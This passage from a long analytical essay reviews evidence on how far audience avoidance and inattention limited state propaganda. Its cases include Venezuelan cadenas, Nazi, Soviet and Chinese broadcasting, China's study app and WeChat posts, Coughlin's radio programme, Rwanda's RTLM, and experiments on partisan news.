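Opponents seem to have left mainly because they disliked the message rather than found it dull. A dull speech should have driven people away from the moderate channels too, yet their news audiences hardly changed on average. The gap between the private channels and VTV also varied by topic. It was widest when the government promised public goods and services, which went largely to Chávez's core voters, and next widest for cadenas about elections. It was narrowest for general reports on the country's progress, which opponents may have found useful.

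When ordinary entertainment replaced the news, the private channels gained on VTV by about as much as they lost to it during cadenas. This makes the political reading less certain, because their viewers may simply have reacted more strongly to any change of programme. But it is hard to explain without politics why cadenas hurt the opposition channels far more than the moderate ones, when entertainment helped both about equally.

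People who had been watching entertainment were much less likely to leave. When a cadena interrupted a soap opera, a film or a match on a private channel, the audience fell by only about 5 percent on average, and the drop was no larger on opposition channels than on moderate ones. People do not choose soap operas by party, so these audiences would have held a mix of political views. This is incidental exposure, in which people come across political content while doing something else. American viewers were in a similar position when they had only three networks.

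The 5 percent figure probably overstates the cadenas' success. Many began in the evening, when television audiences are often growing, so people tuning in may have hidden some of those who switched off. Ratings also measure presence better than attention. A viewer who went to make dinner when Chávez appeared could still have counted as part of his audience.

Viewers with cable could watch something else during a cadena. RCTV reopened as a cable channel in July 2007, and its ratings were 69 percent higher while a cadena was on the broadcast channels. Ratings rose 171 percent for its news and 61 percent for its other programmes, so some viewers were looking for opposition news and others for anything except the speech. The evidence that homes with cable left the broadcast channels faster is weaker. The private channels lost more of their audience in those homes, but the difference was only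 marginally significant, and it was largest for the moderate channels, whereas the model implies it should be largest for the opposition channels.

### How much influence the government lost

Every channel had viewers from both camps, so the fall in a channel's audience does not show how many government opponents switched off. Knight and Tribin therefore fitted their model to the ratings, using election results to set the share of opponents in each city. They also had to separate political taste from habit, since people often stay on a channel because they are already there. They measured habit using soap operas, which women watched more than men did. If a channel still had unusually many women after a soap opera ended, they attributed the excess to habit.

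Viewing habits were strong, and so was dislike of the other side. Compared with moderate news, hostile content reduced the value of watching about seven times as much as friendly content increased it. Soley distinguishes between avoiding one message and approaching another. Opponents did both, since they were drawn to their own side's news and found the government's message unpleasant enough to turn off.

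The two economists then simulated a typical cadena for women in Caracas and Valencia. About 9.8 percent of opposition supporters would watch it, compared with 22.5 percent if nobody could change channel or turn off the set. Being able to avoid the broadcast therefore cut opponents' exposure by 56 percent. Among government supporters, it cut exposure only slightly, from 21.4 percent to 20.4 percent.

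The estimate of lost influence is much less certain, because the study did not measure whether cadenas changed anyone's mind. Knight and Tribin assumed that a cadena would win over 13 percent of the opponents who watched it, the midpoint of a range of 6 to 20 percent from research on other media. On that assumption, cadenas persuade 1.3 percent of all opponents, compared with 2.9 percent if nobody could tune out. The figures are 0.6 and 1.3 percent at the low end of the range, and 2.0 and 4.5 percent at the high end. All of these estimates may be too high, because these viewers had already rejected the president who was speaking.

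The calculation also assumes that viewers who tuned out were as persuadable as those who stayed. People who tune out when Chávez appears are probably harder to convince. If they were half as persuadable, keeping them watching would raise the total from 1.3 to 2.1 percent, not to 2.9. The government may therefore have lost less of its potential influence than the loss of more than half its potential audience among opponents suggests.

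Even in the simulation where nobody can leave, more than three-quarters of opponents miss the cadena because they are not watching any of the five channels when it begins. About six times as many opponents missed each broadcast because they were busy with something else as because they switched off. The government's advantage came from repetition, since it broadcast more than a hundred cadenas a year and someone who was out on Tuesday might have been watching on Thursday.

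Switching off also hurt the opposition. Some viewers who left did not return when the cadena ended, so in the simulation opposition channels had smaller audiences during the following programme too. The government could therefore reduce how much its opponents heard from their own side without persuading them of anything, much as the Chinese authorities do by flooding social media.

### Taking one channel away and leaving another

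A cadena lasted a few hours at most, but in 2007 the government made a permanent change by refusing to renew RCTV's 20-year licence, which expired on 27 May. A new state channel, TVES, took over RCTV's channel number and transmitters overnight. Viewers who kept tuning to that number would now get pro-government news.

In *Opposition Media, State Censorship, and Political Accountability*, Knight and Tribin (2019) found that the channel's news audience collapsed immediately among households without cable. Their alternatives depended on where they lived, because Globovisión's signal covered Caracas and Valencia but not most of the country.

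In those two cities, RCTV's news had reached an average of 8.9 percent of households without cable, and Globovisión's rating rose only from 1.3 to 2.25 percent after the closure. But Globovisión showed nearly 20 hours of news a day, compared with about four on RCTV, so the average household regained about half of the opposition news it had lost, or 78 of 153 minutes a week. In the cities without Globovisión, the average household lost 102 minutes a week and had no other opposition broadcaster.

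Chávez's share of the vote fell across the country after the closure, but it fell by 1.83 percentage points more in municipalities that could receive Globovisión. Knight and Tribin estimate that his share in those places would have risen relative to the rest of the country by 3.58 points if no one had switched channels, and by 11 points if he had closed both stations.

These last two figures assume that each minute of opposition news has the same effect on votes. Knight and Tribin observed a difference of 27 minutes a week, while closing both stations would have created a difference of 159 minutes. The 11-point estimate therefore goes well beyond the evidence, though it is reasonable to expect censorship to work better when it leaves no substitute.

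The gap between the two groups of municipalities later narrowed. Knight and Tribin suggest that people who had lost opposition television learned to discount what they heard, taking the absence of bad news as a sign of censorship rather than good government. If so, people who cannot switch away can still protect themselves at the acceptance step, but only after some time.

In independent work that Knight and Tribin discuss, Kronick and Marshall compared smaller areas with more and less access to cable and reached a different result. Chávez did relatively better where people could still watch RCTV on cable, apparently because those who had lost the channel punished him for it. About 70 percent of Venezuelans disapproved of the closure. Knight and Tribin consider the two findings compatible, since Kronick and Marshall's reflects anger at losing a channel and their own reflects the news that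 a remaining channel supplied. Still, the different results make the effect on votes less certain than the effect on viewing.

Italian viewers responded to a slower change, a shift to the right in public television news after Silvio Berlusconi became prime minister in 2001. Berlusconi owned the country's main private television network, and taking office also gave his coalition influence over public television. Durante and Knight (2012), in *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, compared news content with survey answers about people's favourite news programmes. They found that right-leaning viewers watched public television news more after the shift, while left-leaning viewers moved towards Rai 3, a public channel where the left still had influence. This offset only part of the change in content.

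The Italian evidence covers years and relies on what people told interviewers, so it is less precise than the Venezuelan ratings. But it shows that people don't need a sudden provocation to change channel, and that many stay even when they have time to find something else. More people switched when they had more channels to choose from. Italy replaced analogue television with digital between 2008 and 2012, which gave viewers about ten times as many free channels. Among digital viewers, the audience of the channels Berlusconi controlled fell by 19 percent between the elections of 2008 and 2010. Some of those who left may have been avoiding his politics, while others had probably just found something they liked better.

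By 2019 Venezuelans also had alternatives outside television. In *How Chavismo Stopped Connecting* (Caracas Chronicles, 2019), the media scholar Andrés Cañizalez argues that cadenas had lost their effect under Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. He points out that keeping a politician off television had once been enough to ruin a career, yet the opposition leader Juan Guaidó became popular despite being shut out by the main media. This is his judgement, without audience figures, and people also had more to be angry about by then. But the contrast with 2007 fits the other evidence that controlling the channels holds an audience only while people have few alternatives.

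### Systems that were harder to leave

Chávez's opponents could always turn off the television. Other governments tried to take away that choice, or to make it risky.

The Nazi regime organised communal listening. For important speeches, employers stopped work and gathered their staff around loudspeakers, and party officials put up more loudspeakers in public squares. When Hitler spoke from a Berlin factory on 10 November 1933, work stopped across the country so people could listen. Local party members known as radio wardens organised the events and promoted the regime's cheap radio sets.

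People stayed for the broadcasts because of the other people present, not because of the equipment. A worker could not easily walk out of a hall full of colleagues while a supervisor watched, but at home could turn off the speech or look for a foreign station. The regime made listening to foreign stations a crime in September 1939, but many Germans kept listening in secret.

Nobody measured how closely the factory audiences listened. Informants for the exiled Social Democrats reported boredom and resentment as well as enthusiasm, and the regime's security service later recorded in secret reports that people were tired of repetitive propaganda. The exiles had a reason to exaggerate indifference. The security service had less reason, so its reports are more convincing, but neither set of reports can show what share of a silent crowd was paying attention.

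The Soviet Union relied more on equipment. Its wired radio network connected local relay stations to simple loudspeakers in flats, hostels, workplaces and streets. The speakers had a volume control but no tuning dial, so they could play only what the station sent. They were also cheaper than ordinary radios, so political control was not the only reason for using them. By 1940 wired speakers outnumbered ordinary sets several to one. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the authorities ordered citizens to hand in their radio sets, so most people could hear only wired broadcasts.

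Soviet listeners could still turn down the volume or unplug the speaker. During the war many left it on because it carried air-raid warnings and news from the front. This fits the earlier rule for attention, since the broadcasts now helped listeners with decisions they controlled. At other times a speaker might play quietly all day without anyone following it.

Harvard researchers who interviewed Soviet refugees around 1950 found that many of them, especially peasants, had depended heavily on word of mouth for news. Refugees were not typical Soviet citizens, but their answers suggest that a loudspeaker with one station did not give the state a monopoly on what people heard. After the war, short-wave sets became common and millions of people used them to hear foreign stations, although the government tried to jam them.

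Village loudspeakers in Mao's China gave listeners even less choice. From the 1950s, county stations sent national and local programmes by wire to speakers on poles, in canteens and later in homes. By the mid-1970s the country had more than 100 million speakers. Few villagers owned a radio, and people working in a field could not switch off a speaker on a pole or easily leave their work to get away from the sound.

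The loudspeakers also carried weather forecasts, local opera, farming advice and calls to work. These gave villagers reasons to listen, but they make it hard to know how much attention the political programmes received. In areas where people spoke other dialects, villagers could hear the Mandarin broadcasts without understanding much of them. Nearly everyone in many villages heard the broadcasts, but there are no reliable figures for how closely they listened or how much they understood.

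All three systems were better at compelling people to be present than to pay attention, largely because presence is easier to check. A supervisor can count the people in a hall, and an engineer can make sure that a loudspeaker works, but neither can tell whether someone sitting quietly is listening.

### An app that keeps score

The Chinese study app Xuexi Qiangguo, launched in January 2019, was an attempt to check whether users were paying attention as well. Its name means roughly "study to strengthen the nation" and puns on President Xi Jinping's surname. In *The Dawn of the Little Red Phone*, Bandurski (2019) contrasts the app with party newspapers, which only made official messages available. The app "commands engagement", he writes, because users earn points for what they do with it.

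According to Asia Times, users received a point for opening the app, another for reading an article or watching a video, and up to ten for correct answers in a quiz. Points counted double early in the morning, before work. The app also tracked how long people spent on the material, so opening an article and closing it immediately was not enough.

Employers and the party pressured people to use Xuexi Qiangguo, though nothing on the phone prevented them from using a different app. Tens of millions of party officials had to use it, and departments ranked their members on leaderboards, according to The China Project's *To earn points on China’s little red app* (2019). Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that some people felt pressured to download it, while others hoped it would help their careers. *The Platformization of Propaganda*, a 2021 analysis of the app, emphasises that it lets the state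 assess users' behaviour as well as send them propaganda.

Quiz scores are better evidence of attention than attendance is, because someone who never looked at the material should get more answers wrong. But a quiz only tests whether people can give the official answer, and an ambitious official could study Xi's speeches closely to get a promotion without believing them.

Each point was supposed to show that a person had studied, but people could use software to collect points without studying or even being there. Within two months of the launch, a reporter for The China Project had done this with a free tool downloaded from GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

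## Propaganda made attractive enough to choose

A government that cannot make people pay attention can try to attract their attention by mixing its message with things they want to hear. The Nazi regime did this as well as organising communal listening, because it needed programmes that people would choose to listen to at home.

### A cheap radio and an order not to be boring

The regime first had to get radios into more homes. A set could cost more than a month's wages, according to DW's *Nazi radio propaganda turns 90*, and only about a quarter of German households had one in 1933. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wanted a simple model that ordinary families could afford. The resulting Volksempfänger, or "people's receiver", went on sale at a Berlin radio exhibition in August 1933 for 76 Reichsmarks, and visitors bought 100,000 of them.

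Accounts differ on who paid for the low price. Cooper Hewitt's *The People's Receiver* (2015) describes a government subsidy for production. The historian Ulrike Weckel, in *Media and Their Users in Nazi Germany*, describes pressure on manufacturers to build a set that every shop had to sell at the same price. Her account is probably the better guide because it draws on detailed research into the radio industry. Either way, listeners then paid a fee of two marks a month, most of which went to the propaganda ministry. After a little over three years, a household had spent as much on fees as on the radio.

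The fee limited the audience. Manufacturers sold almost 1.5 million of the sets in two years, mostly to white-collar workers, and then sales fell. Industrial workers told interviewers that they wanted a radio but could not afford one, yet the regime would not lower the fee because it relied on the income. An even cheaper model followed in 1938. The share of households with a radio reached 57.1 percent in 1939 and 65.1 percent in 1941, though these figures are slightly too high because they include sets in offices, factories and taverns. Many people in the countryside said they had no interest in owning a radio.

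People who did buy a Volksempfänger could use it to hear other governments' broadcasts. Weckel reports that it could pick up most of the big European stations, contrary to a popular story that its designers made it unable to receive foreign ones. German broadcasters therefore had to keep listeners from switching to a foreign station as well as from turning the radio off.

Goebbels understood from the start that propaganda had to be attractive. In a speech to radio officials on 25 March 1933, published in *Two Speeches on the Tasks of the Reich Ministry for Public Enlightenment* (Goebbels, 1933), he gave them a first principle: "At all costs avoid being boring." He warned that listeners are irritated when a broadcaster's intention is obvious, and that people would desert the regime if the officials did their work badly. In *The Radio as the Eighth Great Power*, his speech opening the August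 exhibition, he promised room for games, jokes and music as long as they supported the regime's work or at least did not get in its way. He also mocked the previous governments for using radio to distract people with entertainment.

Many radio listeners complained in 1933 that they had heard enough speeches, and in May Goebbels limited broadcast speeches to two a month. From the end of that year his ministry told stations to add more light entertainment, and music took up a growing share of airtime from 1934. Talk dominated again only between the annexation of Austria in March 1938 and the first months of the war.

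In 1934 the Cologne station explained that its main task was to keep Germans ready to receive Hitler's words whenever he chose to speak. Weckel doubts that any schedule could do this, since people may leave a radio on without listening. She considers it speculation to infer from the size of the audience that people paid attention to the politics between the songs, let alone agreed with it.

### What German audiences still chose

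Newspapers let readers skip politics without giving up the paper. In a 1939 survey of villages in Saxony, most subscribers to the local daily read the local news and the advertisements, but fewer than half read the political section.

Secret police informants reported that people were cancelling Nazi Party papers, and that some saw no point in reading more than one paper because they all printed the same things. In Hamburg, however, circulation figures show that by 1938 or 1939 almost every household subscribed to one of three large dailies, all of which followed the government's line. The Hamburg figures are better evidence of how many people took a paper, while the Saxon survey is better evidence of what they did with it. The Party often concealed that it had bought a newspaper, apparently because it thought its name put readers off.

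Cinema ticket sales are a more direct record of what people wanted, since nobody had to buy a ticket. Most films of the period were comedies, melodramas and thrillers without an explicit political message. Two early films about the Nazi movement, *SA-Mann Brand* and *Hans Westmar*, were unpopular with much of the audience, and Goebbels afterwards rejected requests for more like them. Some propaganda films filled cinemas for weeks, including the antisemitic drama *Jud Süß*, but they had stars, exciting plots and large budgets. Millions also saw documentary-style films such as *Triumph des Willens*, but the most successful dramas drew larger audiences.

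A newsreel came with whichever film people chose. In 1940, when German troops were advancing through France, audiences received the newsreels enthusiastically. By the summer of 1944 Germany was losing, and informants reported that people were arriving late or leaving early to avoid the newsreels. Films could still bring people to the cinema by then, but without making them want to watch the propaganda.

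The war also gave people a reason to listen to news on the radio. Many households left their sets on all day so they wouldn't miss a special announcement. But they wanted reliable information, and the regime was not the only source. In polls that the American occupiers took in the last days of the war, about 51 percent of Germans said they had listened to foreign stations. Weckel notes that this listening did not produce political opposition.

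### When entertainment increases attention to politics

Adding entertainment can enlarge an audience, but it leaves less time for propaganda. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

political attention = audience × political share of airtime × attention to it

Suppose a station has a million listeners and gives 40 percent of its airtime to politics, and its listeners are attentive for half of that time. Each hour on air then produces 200,000 hours of attention to politics. Now suppose the station replaces half of its political programmes with dance music, and its audience triples. The table shows two possible results.

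| Schedule | Audience | Political share | Average attention to politics | Hours of political attention per hour on air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 million | 0.4 | 0.5 | 200,000 |
| More music, equally attentive newcomers | 3 million | 0.2 | 0.5 | 300,000 |
| More music, inattentive newcomers | 3 million | 0.2 | 0.23 | 140,000 |

In the last row, the original million listeners still pay attention to half of the political programmes, but the two million who came for the music pay attention to only a tenth. The station has three times its earlier audience but gets 30 percent less attention for its political programmes. To bring that attention back to its earlier level, the newcomers would have to pay attention to a quarter of the political programmes.

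A propagandist might still prefer the last row. It includes 40,000 hours of attention from people who previously heard none of the station's political content and who, in Zaller's model, would resist that content less. If the original listeners already agreed with the government, those hours may persuade more people than the 100,000 hours the station has lost. But a government that mainly wants to keep its supporters enthusiastic would do better with the original schedule.

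Mixing political content with entertainment works best on radio and in cinemas, where avoiding the political part takes some effort. On a phone, a person can open the entertaining item and scroll past the political one, so the entertainment may not draw any more attention to the political content.

### Crab recipes and mayors' meetings

Chinese propagandists faced this problem as audiences moved from television to phones. In the mid-1990s, 200 to 250 million people watched the state television news each night, but by 2019 only 55 to 60 million did. Governments responded with what researchers call soft propaganda. *Soft propaganda* (Lucie Lu, 2026) distinguishes two kinds: non-political material that attracts attention and builds loyalty to an outlet, and political messages presented as entertainment.

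City governments use the first kind on WeChat, a Chinese messaging app that had more than a billion monthly users by the end of 2018. Official accounts can publish articles there, but users see little more than a title and a picture before opening one. In *Capturing Clicks* (2020), Yingdan Lu and Jennifer Pan studied how propaganda staff get people to open these articles. They spent three months working alongside staff in four localities and collected 197,303 titles that 213 city government accounts had published over a year.

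By their estimate, about 48 percent of the content was propaganda, 31 percent had nothing to do with politics, and 18 percent could have been either. The non-political posts included weather forecasts, travel advice and a warning about which parts of a crab not to eat. Staff knew that these were more popular than reports of officials attending meetings, but their superiors expected them to publish propaganda, and non-political posts took up space that could have gone to it.

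Clickbait let propagandists avoid the trade-off, because they could put a teasing title on any article. One city, in a post about its mayor's inspection tour, asked readers to guess where he had been. Lu and Pan's team checked 58,711 titles for nine common devices, such as exaggerated words, numbered lists and questions, and found that 70 percent of the titles used at least one.

That figure depends heavily on punctuation, because the researchers counted a single exclamation mark as clickbait. They also compared the government accounts with three popular commercial and celebrity accounts over three months. With punctuation excluded, 46 percent of government titles used clickbait, close to the 54 percent for the other accounts.

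Clickbait seems to have brought in few extra readers. The average post had 4,097 views. An exaggerated word was associated with about 338 more views, or 8 percent, and an exclamation mark with 283 more, while slang and pronouns were associated with slightly fewer. These are correlations, so livelier subjects may explain part of the difference, although the pattern remained when Lu and Pan controlled for topic. An 8 percent larger audience is useful if nothing is given up to get it, but it would make up for only a small cut in the share of political content, from 48 to about 44 percent.

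A view also shows only that someone opened a post. Posts with exclamation marks or numbered lists in their titles received fewer likes for a given number of views, perhaps because the articles disappointed people. Superiors ranked accounts by their figures, which gave staff their own reason to want clicks. One county office displayed the titles of its 13 posts that had passed 100,000 views in 2018. Officials who need a high ranking may publish whatever attracts clicks, even if it does little for the party's message.

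### Political messages presented as entertainment

Making the political message itself entertaining avoids the loss of airtime. In *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, Mattingly and Yao (2022) tested whether such messages change minds by showing more than 6,800 people in China real videos from television dramas, state-backed social media accounts and state news programmes. Each video had a nationalist message, mostly about foreign violations of China's sovereignty, and already had hundreds of thousands or millions of views.

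The videos made people angrier and more hostile to foreign countries, and the hostility was still measurable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition asking Japan to apologise for its conduct in the Second World War. But the videos did not improve their opinion of the Chinese government's performance or make them less willing to protest against it.

Although the participants had not chosen to watch these videos, the view counts suggest that many other people had. Some of those viewers may have seen them only because a platform promoted them. The message was probably also easy to accept, because resentment of Japan's wartime conduct was already common in China. A government may find it easier to use entertaining stories to strengthen such feelings than to defend an unpopular policy.

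Mattingly and Yao also selected videos that had already succeeded. In their working paper *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu examined a much wider range of material, seven million posts by 96 state-owned media accounts between 2009 and 2023, and ran two randomised experiments. They found that making propaganda more entertaining did not increase engagement and alienated people who wanted serious news. A few very popular videos can therefore give too favourable an impression of soft propaganda as a whole.

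Entertaining propaganda can also hurt a government that contradicts itself. China abandoned its strict COVID controls in late 2022 after its media had defended them for years. *Twisted Tongue* (2025), a study of propaganda around that reversal, found that inconsistent soft propaganda lowered people's ratings of the country's response to the disease.

### A political programme that millions sought out

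People chose to receive propaganda long before chatbots existed. But to keep a voluntary audience, propagandists usually had to mix their message with other material or serve people who already sympathised with them. The American priest Charles Coughlin came closest to escaping this limit. Listeners chose to tune in to his weekly radio programme in the 1930s, although it consisted almost entirely of political and economic commentary.

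*Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) puts Coughlin's audience at 30 million a week. Part of the evidence is a Gallup poll from April 1938, in which 27.5 percent of Americans said they had listened regularly before the 1936 election. They were recalling habits from at least 17 months earlier, and Prior's work on television news shows how much people can overstate such habits. But Coughlin also received more than 10,000 letters a day, many with a small donation, so his audience was clearly large and committed.

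He began building that audience in the 1920s with religious talks and programmes for children, and turned to politics when the Depression came. In the American Economic Association interview *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), Wang explains that people badly wanted to know what had caused the crisis and how it might end. They found Coughlin's political talks worth their time because he offered simple answers in an unusually attractive voice and, as a priest, had the trust of many listeners.

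In 1933 he told listeners that the country's choice was "Roosevelt or Ruin", but by 1936 he was calling President Franklin Roosevelt a liar and supporting a rival candidate. Some people who had tuned in to hear an ally of the president must have ended up listening to a fierce opponent. A listener who chooses a programme for its politics may therefore later hear different politics from it.

Wang estimated the effect by comparing otherwise similar counties that happened to receive Coughlin's signal more or less clearly. A one standard deviation increase in exposure reduced Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 4 percent of its average level. Wang calculates that Coughlin persuaded about 28 percent of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt, which is above the usual range of 6 to 20 percent for news media. If fewer people listened than later said they had, the share he persuaded must have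 been even larger.

Sympathy still mattered. The effect was larger among Catholics, and Coughlin's stations were mostly in regions where many Catholics lived, with none in the South. He was also much better at turning people against Roosevelt than at winning them to his side. William Lemke, the candidate he supported in 1936, received less than 2 percent of the national vote.

Coughlin depended on private stations to sell him airtime. By the late 1930s he was openly antisemitic and defended Nazi Germany. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters adopted a rule against discussing controversial issues in sponsored programmes. Almost no station would sell him time after that, and he went off the air in 1940.

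## How far switching off and inattention limited propaganda's effects

If propaganda failed mainly because people would not listen, it should have worked on those who did. Coughlin's record only partly fits that prediction, since he won few of his listeners over to the candidate he supported. Better evidence comes from comparing places where a radio signal happened to be strong with places where it was weak, and from experiments that change what people read and watch.

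### German radio before and after January 1933

German radio switched almost overnight from supporting the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, to supporting the Nazis, so researchers can compare the effects of opposite messages from the same transmitters. Stations carried almost no politics in the late 1920s. In 1929 the Weimar government began broadcasting political news and speeches that favoured it, and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took control of the stations. In the five weeks before the election of 5 March he spoke on the radio 16 times, having never had access to it before.

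Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, used these changes to estimate radio's effect on the Nazi vote. Radio owners tended to be richer and to live in cities, so simply comparing them with people without radios would be misleading. Instead, the researchers calculated how strong the signal should have been in each of more than 900 districts from the transmitters' position and power and the shape of the land. They then compared districts in the same region, allowing for differences in population, occupation, religion, earlier votes and distance from a large city. Districts with a stronger signal had more radio subscribers, but they had not voted differently in 1928, when radio was still apolitical.

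While radio supported the government, it slowed the growth of the Nazi vote. Where the share of households expected to have a radio subscription was 8.2 percentage points higher, the Nazi vote grew by 1.8 points less between 1928 and 1930. After the Nazis took over the stations, the same difference was associated with a gain about one point larger between November 1932 and March 1933. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in 1930 instead of 18.2, and 41.0 percent in March 1933 instead of 43.9.

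The Nazis' broadcasts were less persuasive per listener than the government's. Assuming four voters listened to each registered set, the persuasion rate was 36.8 percent for the government's message in 1930 and 9.8 percent for the Nazis' in 1933. The comparison is a little unfair, since it is easier to turn people against a party than to win them over to one, and the Nazi campaign was short. The campaign was also aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio, so many of the people most likely to respond were not in the audience.

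In March 1933, each additional percentage point of households with a radio added an estimated 0.13 points to the Nazi gain, and the average district had about 23 radios per 100 households. If that relationship held, a radio in every home would have added almost 13 points instead of 2.9. This goes far beyond the range of the data, but it suggests that limited reach severely reduced radio propaganda's effect in 1933. Most households lacked a radio because of its price, not because the broadcasts bored them or they disliked them. Listeners mostly wanted sport, music and culture, and they heard the politics because it was on the same station.

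### Towns where the broadcasts backfired

By the late 1930s many more households had a radio, and the Nazis fully controlled broadcasting. Adena and colleagues tested whether antisemitic propaganda led ordinary Germans to act against Jews. They counted deportations of Jews before 1942, which often began with a denunciation by a neighbour, and antisemitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. A one standard deviation increase in radio signal strength raised deportations from a town by 21 percent and letters by 22 percent. It had no clear effect on the attacks on synagogues in November 1938, which party officials had organised.

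These averages combine opposite effects in different towns. The team measured local antisemitism by whether a town's residents had attacked its Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350. In towns where they had, radio's effect was about three to four times the average. In towns that had a medieval Jewish community but no pogrom, a stronger signal reduced deportations by 28 percent and letters by 45 percent.

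Inattention cannot explain the backfire. If people in the more tolerant towns had turned off the radio or ignored it, a stronger signal would have made no difference there. The stronger signal reduced denunciations, so people must have heard enough of the propaganda to react against it. Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the claims were false concluded that the regime was worse than they had thought, and may have become more willing to hide Jews. In these towns, listeners' rejection of the propaganda limited its effect, and a larger audience made it less successful.

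Whether a town had a medieval pogrom is only a rough indicator of what its people believed in 1937, and the towns may have differed in other ways. But the general pattern also appears with a more recent measure, the vote for an antisemitic party in 1924. Radio's effect on deportations was about twice as large where that vote was one standard deviation above average, and there was usually no effect in the quarter of places where the vote was lowest. So the evidence that propaganda worked best on people who already leaned towards it is stronger than the evidence that it backfired on the rest.

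Radio could also have increased denunciations without changing anyone's beliefs, by letting antisemites know that the authorities would not punish them. Adena and colleagues point out that this could not explain why radio made people in tolerant towns less likely to denounce their neighbours, so at least part of the effect must come from changed views. This question is harder to settle in Rwanda.

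### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994 extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the murder of hundreds of thousands of people from the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, founded by Hutu hard-liners the year before, had built a large audience with popular music, phone-in programmes and gossip. During the genocide it called for the killing of Tutsi civilians, named individuals and sometimes told listeners where to find them.

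Rwanda's hills block radio signals in some places. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared local reception of the propaganda station RTLM with the number of people later prosecuted for taking part in the genocide. He estimated that the station led about 51,000 people to take part and accounted for roughly 10 percent of the violence. More of the effect on militia violence came from spillovers into neighbouring villages than from villages that received the signal. If that is right, propaganda can have effects well beyond its audience, because listeners influence people who did not hear it.

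Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that being able to receive a station does not mean listening to it. Adena and colleagues could check their signal estimates against subscriptions, but the Rwandan study had no similar record of who listened. Reception was also poor in most places. The signal covered only 10 percent of the median locality and at least half of just 104 of the 1,065 localities. When Danning tested the statistical model on places left out when fitting it, adding radio reception did not improve its predictions of violence.

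A factor responsible for a tenth of the violence could still be too small to improve a noisy forecast, so the prediction test is weaker evidence against an effect than it seems. The missing data on listening are a bigger problem. Random errors in measuring an audience usually make an effect look smaller, so they would not create one by themselves. But places with good reception may have differed from others in ways that also affected the violence, which is difficult to rule out without knowing who listened. Danning also notes that other researchers have struggled to find a strong connection between RTLM and participation in the killing.

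Even if the 10 percent estimate is correct, it does not show how many people the station persuaded. A militia member who used a broadcast to find a victim had already decided to kill. An earlier version of the study, Yanagizawa-Drott (2012), included a model in which radio increases violence by helping people coordinate, as well as through any direct effect of its content. Scott Straus, a political scientist quoted by Good Authority, thinks the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. If so, the station had its effect partly because soldiers, officials and neighbours were already killing people.

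### Experiments that let people choose

Most persuasion experiments use forced exposure, in which participants have to read or watch whatever the researchers give them. In *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?*, the political scientists Arceneaux and Johnson (2012) made some participants watch partisan cable news and others watch entertainment, but they also gave a third group a remote control and let them switch among all the same programmes.

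Partisan news had less influence on the group that could change the channel with a remote control. Arceneaux and Johnson give two reasons. Some people watched entertainment instead, which lowered the average effect across the group. Those who chose the news also tended to have firmer political views, which the news was less likely to change.

Suppose that forced exposure to a programme moves people's opinions by 4 points on average. If only 30 percent of people choose the programme and they respond like everyone else, the average effect across the whole group is 1.2 points. If they also hold firmer views, which halve their response, the average effect is 0.6 points. Researchers who measure only the 0.6 cannot tell how much of the reduction came from the smaller audience and how much from its firmer views.

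To separate the two, researchers need to know what people in the forced group would have chosen. For *Persuading the Enemy* (2019), De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues asked 7,298 Americans early in a survey whether they would rather read an article from Fox News (conservative), MSNBC (liberal) or the Food Network. After some unrelated questions, half received an article from one of the three at random and half chose for themselves. The political articles were about legalising marijuana and almost identical apart from the side they took. Participants then answered ten questions about drugs, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

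| Article people said they would choose | Effect of having to read Fox rather than MSNBC |
|---|---|
| Food Network | 0.04 |
| Fox News | 0.035 |
| MSNBC | 0.018 (not statistically significant) |

For comparison, people who freely chose Fox scored 0.16 higher than those who freely chose MSNBC. Among people who preferred to read about food, the effect of one article was about a quarter of that gap.

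Arceneaux and Johnson conclude that the people partisan news could most easily sway are also the most likely to avoid it. The table supports this only weakly, because the estimates for people who preferred food and people who preferred Fox are nearly the same. On this evidence, choice weakens partisan news mainly by shrinking its audience, and only a little by removing the people who are easiest to persuade.

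The two studies also differ on the effect of seeing opposing views. Arceneaux and Johnson found that making people watch the other side's news hardened their opinions. De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues found no such backlash, and estimated that having each side read the other's article would cut the gap between them from 0.16 to about 0.10. Their choice of topic may have made a backlash less likely, because the parties were less divided over marijuana than over the health care reforms that Arceneaux and Johnson used in one of their experiments.

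Neither set of results is very secure. Almost one in five people who said they would choose a particular article picked a different one when they had the chance. If those people respond even slightly differently from the rest, the effects in the table become uncertain. A difference of 0.02 on the scale would leave open whether the effect on people who preferred food was above zero.

In pretests, the researchers offered several entertainment articles instead of one, and such a large majority chose entertainment that studying the people who didn't would have required a much bigger and more expensive sample. Television and phones offer thousands of alternatives, so experiments with three options probably understate how many people would avoid politics altogether.

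### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

Political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers to test what happens when people change their viewing for weeks. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, they offered 304 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN, a rival channel more critical of President Trump, during September 2020. The other 459 carried on as usual. The paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week and took regular quizzes to check that they were paying attention.

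The channels differed in which subjects they covered as well as in their opinions. Columbia Journalism Review reports that CNN concentrated that month on COVID and the integrity of the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. Broockman and Kalla use the term partisan coverage filtering for a channel's practice of reporting what helps its side and leaving out the rest. A viewer who never changes channel is unlikely to notice what is missing.

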